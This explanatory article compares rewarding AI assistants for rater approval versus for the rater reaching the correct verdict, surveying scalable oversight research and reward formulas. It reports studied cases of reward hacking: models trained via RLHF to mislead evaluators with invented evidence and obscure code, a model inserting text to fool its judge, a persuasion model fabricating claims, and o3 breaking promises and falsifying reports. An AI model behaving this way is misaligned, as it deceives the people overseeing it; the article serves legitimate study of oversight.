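# Rewarding AI assistance by whether the assisted rater reaches the correct verdict

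## What does it mean to reward help by the rater's verdict?

Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model judge their answers, then making answers like the approved ones more likely. This works only as well as the judging does. Once answers become too long or too technical for people to check unaided, a second model can help them, for instance by pointing out an error or finding a source. Developers must train the second model too, and they can reward it either when the person likes its help or when the person reaches the correct conclusion after reading it.

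The usual way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model, a network that predicts which clip a person would prefer, to these choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the agent to raise the predicted reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same basic method for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then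 optimise the language model against that reward model. They now also use a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result. In RLHF the reward is at best a proxy, in Lambert's word, because it tracks people's choices, which depend on what they notice.

### Why raters need help

Raters can miss much of what happened. BlueDot Impact, which runs a course on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that learned to hover a simulated hand in front of a ball instead of grasping it, which made people think it had done the task. The same problem can arise with written answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if an evaluator doesn't check carefully, a model might learn to give solutions that look good but contain systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

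Raters sometimes cannot check work carefully. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons: the subject may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network, and some effects appear late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Experience only partly solves this problem. The contractors who reviewed code for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of five years with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but some still lacked knowledge they needed, for example of a particular Python library.

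Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the difficulty of overseeing models that may be better than their overseers at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Amodei and colleagues used the phrase slightly differently in 2016, to mean making effective use of limited human oversight. It also reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

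Using a model to help the rater makes sense only if judging the help is easier than judging the answer. It often is. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. But Saunders and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail, for instance when a question about how to solve climate change depends on complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

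### Two ways to reward the same help

The question is the task a user sets, and the answer is what a model produces, whether a paragraph or a thousand lines of code. The rater is the person or model that examines the answer and gives a verdict, such as that the program is correct or the claim is false. When a language model does the rating, researchers usually call it a judge. In training, the verdict often becomes the reward for the model that wrote the answer, so a mistaken verdict teaches that model to produce more answers like the one misjudged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use of verdicts, with a weaker model labelling the answers of a stronger one.

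Assistance is anything a model gives the rater to help with the verdict, such as a summary, a set of search results or a critique. A model that writes critiques is called a critic. Saunders and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: answering a question, writing a critique given the question and an answer, judging yes or no whether the answer contains flaws, and judging yes or no whether a given critique is valid and helpful. They used one model for all four tasks and trained it jointly on answering and critiquing, so that the critic would have any information about mistakes that the answering model had.

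Ground truth is the correct verdict, known independently of the rater and the assistant, and a label is a recorded instance of it. If the label came from a second rater who had read the same misleading critique, both raters could make the same mistake, and the first rater's wrong verdict would match the label.

An approval reward is the score the rater gives the assistance, or how often the rater prefers it to an alternative. A rater-accuracy reward depends on whether the assisted rater's verdict matches the ground truth. In its simplest form, the assistant earns one point for a match and nothing otherwise. Developers can compute an approval reward for any question, since they need only the rater's opinion. For a rater-accuracy reward, they need a ground-truth label but not the rater's opinion of the assistance.

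Rewarding the rater is a different intervention. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which human raters received a bonus for correct ratings while a model supplied them with evidence and, in one version, its own reasoning and judgements. Such a bonus may make raters more careful, but it does not reward the assistant for giving better help.

### A program with a hidden bug

McAleese and colleagues give a small example that shows how the two rewards differ. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. The model's solution uses startswith to check that the file's absolute path begins with "/safedir". The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt also begins with that text, so this sensible-looking check lets the function open a file it should refuse.

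This is program A. Program B is a repaired version that resolves any symbolic links (shortcuts that point elsewhere) and then compares whole directory names with the function commonpath. The example also involves three critiques and a hypothetical rater who knows Python reasonably well but has never come across this trap.

The first critique, on program A, is polished. It praises the structure, suggests a clearer error message for missing files and concludes that the path check is sound. The rater passes the program. The second, also on program A, is blunt: "startswith is wrong here, try /safedir_old/passwords.txt." The rater tries it, sees the file open and fails the program. The third, on program B, wrongly warns in confident, technical language that commonpath lets in directories with similar names. The rater does not know the function, trusts the warning and fails a working program.

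The approval scores below, on a scale of 1 to 7, are invented, but a rater who values thoroughness and good manners might give similar ones.

| Critique | Rater's verdict | Ground truth | Approval reward | Rater-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, misses the bug in A | Correct | Incorrect | 6 | 0 |
| False alarm about B | Incorrect | Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Blunt, finds the bug in A | Incorrect | Incorrect | 4 | 1 |

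The polished critique ranks first on approval and the blunt one last. On accuracy, the blunt one ranks first and the other two tie, since both left the rater with a wrong verdict. A critic trained on approval would drift towards reassuring prose and plausible warnings, while one trained on accuracy would score higher by giving the rater a counterexample they can run.

The scores in the approval column could have been different. A rater who had just watched the forbidden file open might give the blunt critique a 7, and a rater who already knew about the bug would surely mark the polished one down. McAleese and colleagues did something similar by having contractors insert bugs into programs, so that the people comparing critiques knew of at least one real fault to look for. They did this because the quality of a critique is hard to reduce to one score. They give the example of choosing between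 a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and one that has no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. They asked contractors to score several features separately, including whether the critique caught the known bug, whether it included invented ones, and how helpful it was overall. A rater-accuracy reward would favor the critique that found the serious bug if it led the rater to fail the program, and the false claim would not lower its reward unless it changed the verdict.

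The accuracy reward depends on the verdict the rater reaches after reading the help, whatever the help contains. If the rater had tested the false alarm on program B, found that the function refused the similar directory, and passed the program, the false critique would have earned a full point. A rater who already knew the startswith trap would have failed program A even after reading the polished critique, so that critique would also have earned a point. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a critique. The reward becomes informative when averaged over many questions and raters, because help that tends to mislead lowers the average.

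### Where the idea came from

By 2018, researchers had already proposed training models as assistants to help human raters judge accurately, but these proposals mostly did not reward the assistant for the rater's accuracy.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train an agent from a user's feedback on a task the user can judge. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent on a harder task, and the process repeats for still harder tasks. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole drafts to provide a reward would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. The same user trains the helpers by evaluating their help, so every level uses an approval reward. When one agent proposes a plan and another responds with assistance, the user trains the helper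 by judging its assistance in light of the plan, and trains the planner by judging the plan with the help of that assistance. Bowman and colleagues describe the family of methods in the same way, with people supervising the critique assistant by the same means as the main model.

Leike and colleagues hint at one alternative. When a helper proposes how to split an evaluation into parts, they suggest that feedback on the proposal might come from later real-world outcomes. They do not develop the idea, and they leave open whether small errors by the helpers would grow into larger ones at higher levels.

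Debate, the other proposal of that year, has a different reward rule. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. If the two defend opposite answers and one of them is right, the agent with the right answer is rewarded exactly when the judge reaches the correct verdict. But its opponent earns the same reward when the judge gets it wrong, and the reward rule does not take into account which agent is right. The scheme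 relies on the debate to favour the truth, based on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues left the truth out of the agents' reward because they wanted a method for questions whose answers nobody knows. Knowing the truth during the game is, in their words, "exactly what we hope to do without". They measured the judge's accuracy only to check the method, in a small test with images of handwritten digits. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

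By 2022, language models could write critiques good enough to test with real evaluators, and Saunders and colleagues found that their critic helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They trained it to imitate critiques written by people, without using any reward. In an appendix, they compare the incentives in several schemes that might come next. Two-step debate would reward answers for which no critique exists that humans judge valid, and two-step recursive reward modelling would reward answers in which humans find no flaws with a critic's help. Both schemes base the reward on human judgement, which they recognise as a weakness because a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to predict how contractors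 would rank critiques for overall quality. They were therefore still rewarding human approval, though the raters often knew where a bug was.

This research did use ground truth to evaluate results. Bowman and colleagues built their experiments on sandwiching, an idea from Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task where a model knows more than the non-experts who oversee it but less than a set of experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts take part only at the end of each round, when they grade the result. Using such grades as the assistant's reward would be a small change, but it gives up the goal of working without known answers, at least during training.

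*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes an experiment that rewards help by the rater's verdict. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater.) One model, Alice, solves problems and stays fixed during training. A second model, Bob, assesses her solutions for a judge. Under B-judge, Bob gets a reward when his own assessment matches the ground truth. Under B-convince, he gets it when he convinces the judge of the correct verdict, so he gets nothing for recognising Alice's mistake unless the judge recognises it too.

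## Why not reward the help that raters prefer?

Approval rewards need no ground-truth labels, and raters' opinions of an answer are usually related to its quality. But when raters cannot check a claim, they score a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer, so training reinforces both.

Suppose, for example, that a model writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct, with an argument for each. A rater accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 54 + 16 = 70 approvals. The rater's verdict is right 78 times, on the 54 correct answers accepted and the 24 wrong ones rejected. Now the model learns to argue better for its wrong answers, and the rater accepts 65% of them. Approvals rise to 80 while right verdicts fall to 68, because each extra wrong answer the rater accepts adds one approval and removes one right verdict.

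The model can also earn approval honestly, by getting more answers right or explaining the right ones better. If the rater can run the program or look up the quotation, a more convincing argument for a wrong answer wins little extra approval. If the rater can't check, the model gets the same reward for approval however it wins it, and training will tend to favour whichever method is easiest to learn. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task any better.

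### What people prefer and what helps them

Even before any training, the help people prefer can differ from the help that is most useful to them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Users picked the plan they thought would help them more, then worked through one of the two, chosen at random, with a calculator or a search tool. This let the researchers compare the plans people preferred with the plans that led to faster and more accurate answers.

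The preferred plan was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia; guessing would give 50% in both. Six reward models of the kind used in RLHF picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time. Users did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they preferred, so they didn't know what suited them personally either. They tended to prefer plans that were short or familiar. For a question about a basketball player's average, most users chose a plan that began by totalling her points over all her games. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan.

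The result may make preferences look like worse predictors than they are. Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the ranking of the two plans is noisy, and noise pulls any predictor's accuracy towards 50%. People also chose before trying the plans, when they could not see that a suggested search would lead to the wrong page. Ratings given afterwards might be more accurate. A rater-accuracy reward would have given the model a point when the person using its plan reached the right answer, regardless of which plan people preferred. But it would have ignored speed, which Balepur and colleagues count as part of helping.

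Another problem is over-reliance, where people accept an assistant's conclusion when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool other fact-checkers. People were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT and 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia. Judging a claim took about one minute with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages.

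The averages combine two opposite effects. When ChatGPT had reached the right conclusion, its explanation raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87%. When it had reached the wrong one, its explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, while people reading the Wikipedia passages scored 54% on the same claims. Participants often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted a source, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Compared with a single explanation, showing one for each side raised accuracy to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong but lowered it to 73% on those it had got right.

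Si and colleagues did not train a model or ask which kind of help people preferred, so the experiment shows only that readers can't reliably spot a bad explanation. A rater-accuracy reward would have given explanations and passages almost the same average score, but nothing to the explanations that misled people. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be correct and the passages otherwise. By their figures, a helper that always chose correctly between the two would bring accuracy to about 80%, so this reward would favour learning to make that choice.

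### What training does with the gap

The best-known evidence that RLHF can widen the gap comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. For the stories, they used a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they gave one point for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

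People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. True accuracy barely changed, but the verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
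| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more believable evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the benchmark.

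These results need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story. The answering model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers.

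Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model. The programming setup had a milder version of the fault, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they doubted that this explained most of the effect there. They also accepted the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

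Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is fair, since many raters are in that position, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer. The story results are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, and weaker evidence than the programming results, but they still show what an approval reward can do when neither the model nor the rater has the facts.

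Wen and colleagues tested something close to a rater-accuracy reward. They rewarded the model for correct answers and ignored the rater. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than under the approval reward. But the model's explanations of its answers about stories were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Under a rater-accuracy reward, the model would have been rewarded for a correct choice only if its explanation also led the rater to the right answer.

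Rewarding rater accuracy would have caused another problem, because the same model wrote both the answer and the argument. The model could choose the wrong option, defend it so badly that the rater picked the other one, and earn a full point for the correct verdict. A rater-accuracy reward fits better when the helper assesses an answer it cannot change, as Bob does with Alice's solutions. The reward also couldn't have made up for the missing pages of the story.

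### More capable raters and more persuasive models

A better rater should make it harder for a model to learn misleading outputs. Developers can now use a reasoning model as the rater, which works through a problem before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models used as judges with judges that score immediately. They treated a large model's scores as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and used those judges to train other models on general requests.

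Models trained with the immediate judges ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a small Llama model had learned to decline requests and add text that misled the judge about what a good reply would be. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time. It still worked after Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions to target it.

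A rater-accuracy reward would have changed little here if the gold standard's scores had been the labels, since the same text fooled both judges. Labels from people would have fixed the problem, because anyone can see that a refusal is not a short story, but a reward based on those people's approval would have fixed it too. The failure happened because the raters missed one trick, and better raters would have prevented it under either reward.

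Some experiments reward persuasion whether or not the conclusion is true. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had one model act as prosecutor and another as juror in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was essentially how far the juror moved towards conviction. When the juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Logical arguments also tended to go with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on how the prosecutor achieved the shift.

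*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with 76,977 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

If the prosecutor had been rewarded for the rater's accuracy, it would have gained nothing by getting an innocent defendant convicted, but it could still have gained by inventing evidence against a guilty one. Matters of political opinion mostly have no correct verdict to reward, though a developer could test whether people came away with accurate beliefs about the facts.

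Besides particular tricks, training may teach a model to aim at whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

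The copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The early copies broke it 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. The late copies broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. A second test, on falsifying reports, had similar results. Højmark and colleagues argue that with a flawed grader, a model like this will pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

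This worry applies to reinforcement learning in general, and a rater-accuracy reward could produce the same tendency. On questions with reliable labels, a helper that aimed at the labelled verdict would be much closer to what developers want than one that aimed at approval. But that is little evidence of how it would behave if it knew no label existed.

### When approval is the better reward

For some tasks, developers want to improve raters' opinion of the output. A short story, for example, has no correct verdict, so a rater-accuracy reward can't be used. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. When a weaker judge supplied the reward, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then fell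 within a few hundred steps. The best version during training achieved only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for research plans.

Ye and Benton largely solved this by periodically collecting the expert's written assessments of new outputs and retraining the weaker judge on them. For research plans, this matched the full gain from training on the expert's own scores with a tenth as many expert assessments. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with as few as a twentieth as many, and all of it with a third as many. So reward hacking against an approval reward can partly be prevented by keeping the judge up to date, at least while a competent expert can still judge the work. However, the same expert also scored the final results, so they show that the expert liked the research plans more, but not whether the experiments would have worked.

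Even where correct answers exist, raters' preferences provide information that accuracy doesn't. Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for what helps could be paternalistic, like making people eat their vegetables. A critique can lead to the right verdict and still be rude or needlessly long, and people may stop reading help they dislike. Developers could use preferences to choose between two critiques that lead raters to the right verdict equally often.

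Approval also works for tasks with correct answers when raters can check those answers, as the repaired story experiment suggests. Paying for labels makes most sense when a correct verdict exists but raters often miss it, as with a subtle bug or a claim buried in a long document. Labels also cost the most in these cases, unless someone planted the bug and so already knows the correct verdict.

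## How is the reward computed?

Once a developer has a set of labeled answers, training the assistant means repeating one short procedure many thousands of times. The reward is simple to calculate, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing which answers to include and getting meaningful verdicts from raters.

### One training step

A training step starts with a labelled item, such as program A with its hidden `startswith` bug and the label "incorrect". The assistant writes several critiques of it, which differ because language models choose their words partly at random. For each critique, a rater reads the program and only that critique, then gives a verdict. The developer compares the verdict with the label to compute the critique's reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the assistant more likely to write the critiques with above-average rewards and less likely to write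 the others.

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics of maths solutions in much this way, with five critiques for each solution. They rewarded the critic based on whether its own verdict was correct, as B-judge does for Bob, so there was no separate rater.

A model acting as judge may give different verdicts when it rereads the same text, so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* the judge gave eight verdicts on every exchange, and their average became the reward. Suppose four critiques of program A lead the judge to fail it in 2, 4, 6 and 8 of eight readings. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with an average of 0.625. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm Yang and colleagues used, subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375.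 It then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. The results, called advantages, determine how far each critique's probability moves. If every critique earns the same reward, because the judge always finds the bug or never does, the advantages are all zero and the assistant learns nothing from that item.

Developers often add penalties for things other than the rater's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a deduction for critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words and a flat reward of −1 for output in the wrong format.

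### Scoring the verdict

The one-point reward for a correct verdict needs only a yes or no from the rater:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and R = 0 otherwise.

A rater can also state a probability that the answer is correct. Let q be the probability this gives to the true verdict, so that a rater who thinks program A is 30% likely to be correct has q = 0.7. Two common scores are:

Logarithmic: R = ln q

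Brier: R = −(1 − q)²

| Probability given to the true verdict | Right or wrong | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| 55% | 1 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 45% | 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 5% | 0 | −3.00 | −0.90 |
| 0% | 0 | −∞ | −1 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, a critique that raises the rater's confidence in the correct verdict from 45% to 55% gains a full point, while one that raises it from 55% to 95% gains nothing. The other two scores give credit for both. They are also proper scoring rules, so a rater scored by them does best on average by reporting an honest belief. This doesn't settle whether they also make the assistant honest.

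In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used the logarithmic score to train a model to say how sure it was. They turned a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the subject. The model wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the true answer. A paragraph that confidently gave a wrong answer would earn a very low reward, while one that gave 60% to one answer and 30% to another would earn a higher reward if either was right. During training, smaller models acted as the reader.

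The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so one rater who types 0% for something true can outweigh thousands of sensible forecasts. This is why Band and colleagues did not use it to evaluate their finished model. The Brier score never falls below −1, so it is safer with careless raters.

### Uplift and the unassisted rater

A rater who fails program A 70% of the time after reading a critique may have needed no help. Uplift takes this into account by subtracting b, the rater's accuracy on the same item without assistance:

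Uplift = R − b

For a given item, b is the same whatever the assistant writes, so subtracting it lowers every critique's score equally and doesn't change which critique is best. If the algorithm compares each critique's reward R with its group's average reward M, subtracting b has no effect, because (R − b) − (M − b) = R − M.

The baseline helps developers choose items. If raters already judge a program correctly 98% of the time, the best possible critique adds only two percentage points, whereas it can add far more if they succeed 10% of the time, provided that some of the assistant's critiques help. Developers can find items with a low baseline and helpful critiques by collecting unassisted verdicts first and then trying a few critiques on each item.

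Dropping all the easy items would be a mistake, though. A false alarm can turn a nearly certain right verdict into a wrong one, and the assistant needs to lose reward when that happens. If only the items that raters got wrong unaided were left, the assistant could also earn high reward by always arguing against the obvious verdict.

*ReCrit* (2026), on training models to reconsider scientific solutions, bases the reward on whether the solution was right before and after reconsideration. The reward is 1 for a wrong solution that becomes right, 0.6 for a right one that stays right, −0.1 for a wrong one that stays wrong, and −1 for a right one that becomes wrong. If a developer scored raters' verdicts before and after a critique in the same way, a right final verdict would earn 1.1 points more than a wrong one for a rater who began wrong, and 1.6 points more for a rater who began right. The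 ranking of critiques for a given starting verdict would not change, but misleading a rater who was right would matter more than failing to correct one who was wrong.

None of these formulas accounts for why the verdict improved. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses a similar problem in selecting critiques for a model that revises its own answers. Because a vague critique might happen to precede a correct revision, a critique passes only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. Comparing critiques of the same item already removes some undeserved credit, because they all earn the same reward if the rater would have been right anyway. A usefulness check removes more, but it makes the reward depend partly on an opinion of the help again, with the weaknesses of an approval reward.

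Uplift can also help when comparing groups of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a model's arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group with a single adviser. Debate's advantage is 9 points in final accuracy and 19 points in uplift. The ten-point gap between the groups at the start was probably due to chance, in which case final accuracy understates debate's advantage and uplift overstates it.

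### When most answers are correct

Suppose that 90 of 100 programs are correct. If an assistant calls every program "fine" without reading it, and the rater believes it, the rater is right 90% of the time. A second assistant looks for bugs. With its help, the rater rejects 8 of the 10 flawed programs but also 12 of the 90 correct ones, so accuracy is only 86%. A reward for correct verdicts would therefore favour the first assistant.

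Two other measures avoid this by taking into account how the rater does on each kind of program. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the rater passes and TN the number of flawed ones the rater fails. FP counts flawed answers passed, and FN counts correct answers failed. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

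The reward is 1 for perfect verdicts, around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. If the rater passes every item, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually record the result as 0.

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each class:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for flawed answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

| Assistant | Good programs passed | Flawed programs failed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
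|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "fine" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Looks for bugs | 78 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.50 |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because judges who hear only from the model that wrote an answer tend to agree with that model, which would inflate their accuracy whenever most answers were right. It also points out that passing a flawed answer does more damage in training than failing a good one, which only withholds a reward.

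Both measures need a whole set of verdicts, so they can't serve directly as the reward for a single critique. During training, developers balance the items instead. The imbalance can go either way. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the solutions it had to judge were correct early on, and about 45% later. Let s be the share of correct solutions, P₁ the critic's accuracy on correct ones and P₂ its accuracy on wrong ones. Leaving out a constant, the average reward is:

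sP₁ + (1 − s)P₂

If the critic can raise one accuracy only by lowering the other by the same amount, it earns a higher average reward by favouring the more common class. When s is 10%, each percentage point moved from P₁ to P₂ adds 0.8 points to the average reward, so the critic learns to call solutions wrong when in doubt.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first divides the reward for each class by how common the class is. In the example of 100 programs, a right verdict on a flawed program would count nine times as much as a right verdict on a good one. The second keeps one correct and one wrong solution to each question and discards questions where all the solutions were right or all were wrong. On a balanced test, critics trained on a random sample judged 74.9% of solutions correctly, compared with 77.4% for critics trained with weights and 78.6% for critics trained on balanced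 pairs. The difference between the two remedies is small, but balanced sampling has a practical advantage because weighting can let a few rare items, and any mistakes in their labels, dominate the training. *TIM-PRM* (2025) uses weights in a related setting, giving more influence to examples with errors so that a model that checks reasoning does not learn to answer "correct" every time.

A weight can also have no effect without anyone noticing. If the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and the group contains only critiques of one item, the division cancels a weight of nine applied to all its rewards. The developer has to apply the weight after that division, or balance the sample.

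The reward doesn't have to weigh the two errors equally. Yang and colleagues also tried giving 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a correct one. Under that rule, passing a solution earns a critic more on average only if the solution is more than 57% likely to be correct, and their critics became stricter. Training on a balanced mix of good and bad programs can also cause too many false alarms if bugs are rare in actual use. If only 1% of programs had bugs, the second assistant in the table would lead the rater to fail about 13% of the good programs and 80% of the bad ones, so about 94% of the rejected programs would be fine.

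### How many verdicts are enough?

Verdicts vary from rater to rater and from item to item, so an experiment needs many of them to tell a good assistant from a slightly better one. The usual calculation asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent verdicts needed in each condition is roughly:

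n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this calculation, telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 verdicts per condition, or nearly 3,000 in all. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 per condition, and telling 60% from 61% takes more than 37,000.

Experiments with people are usually far smaller. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 507 across five conditions. With about 100 people per condition, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of around 20 points. In one comparison, people who judged the claim they had seen debated were right 57.6% of the time, and people who judged a related claim were right 58.4%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. But their 95% interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so accuracy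 could also be about 13 points lower on related claims.

Using the same items with and without assistance largely cancels out differences in difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares verdicts on the same set of nearly a thousand programming problems with and without a critic. It found no clear benefit from the critic for two pairs of models, and it calculates that the comparison would probably have detected a benefit of 3 to 5 points of macro-F1.

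Training can tolerate more noise than an experiment can. Small random errors in the rewards tend to cancel over thousands of steps, so no single comparison between critiques has to be conclusive. But noise slows learning, so it helps to average several verdicts on each critique. If a judge reaches the right verdict 60% of the time, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points for a single verdict and 17 for the average of eight independent verdicts.

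More verdicts on the same item provide little information about other items. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that its estimates of certainty are too high for this reason. It treats several attempts at one question as independent, although the question's difficulty largely determines all their outcomes.

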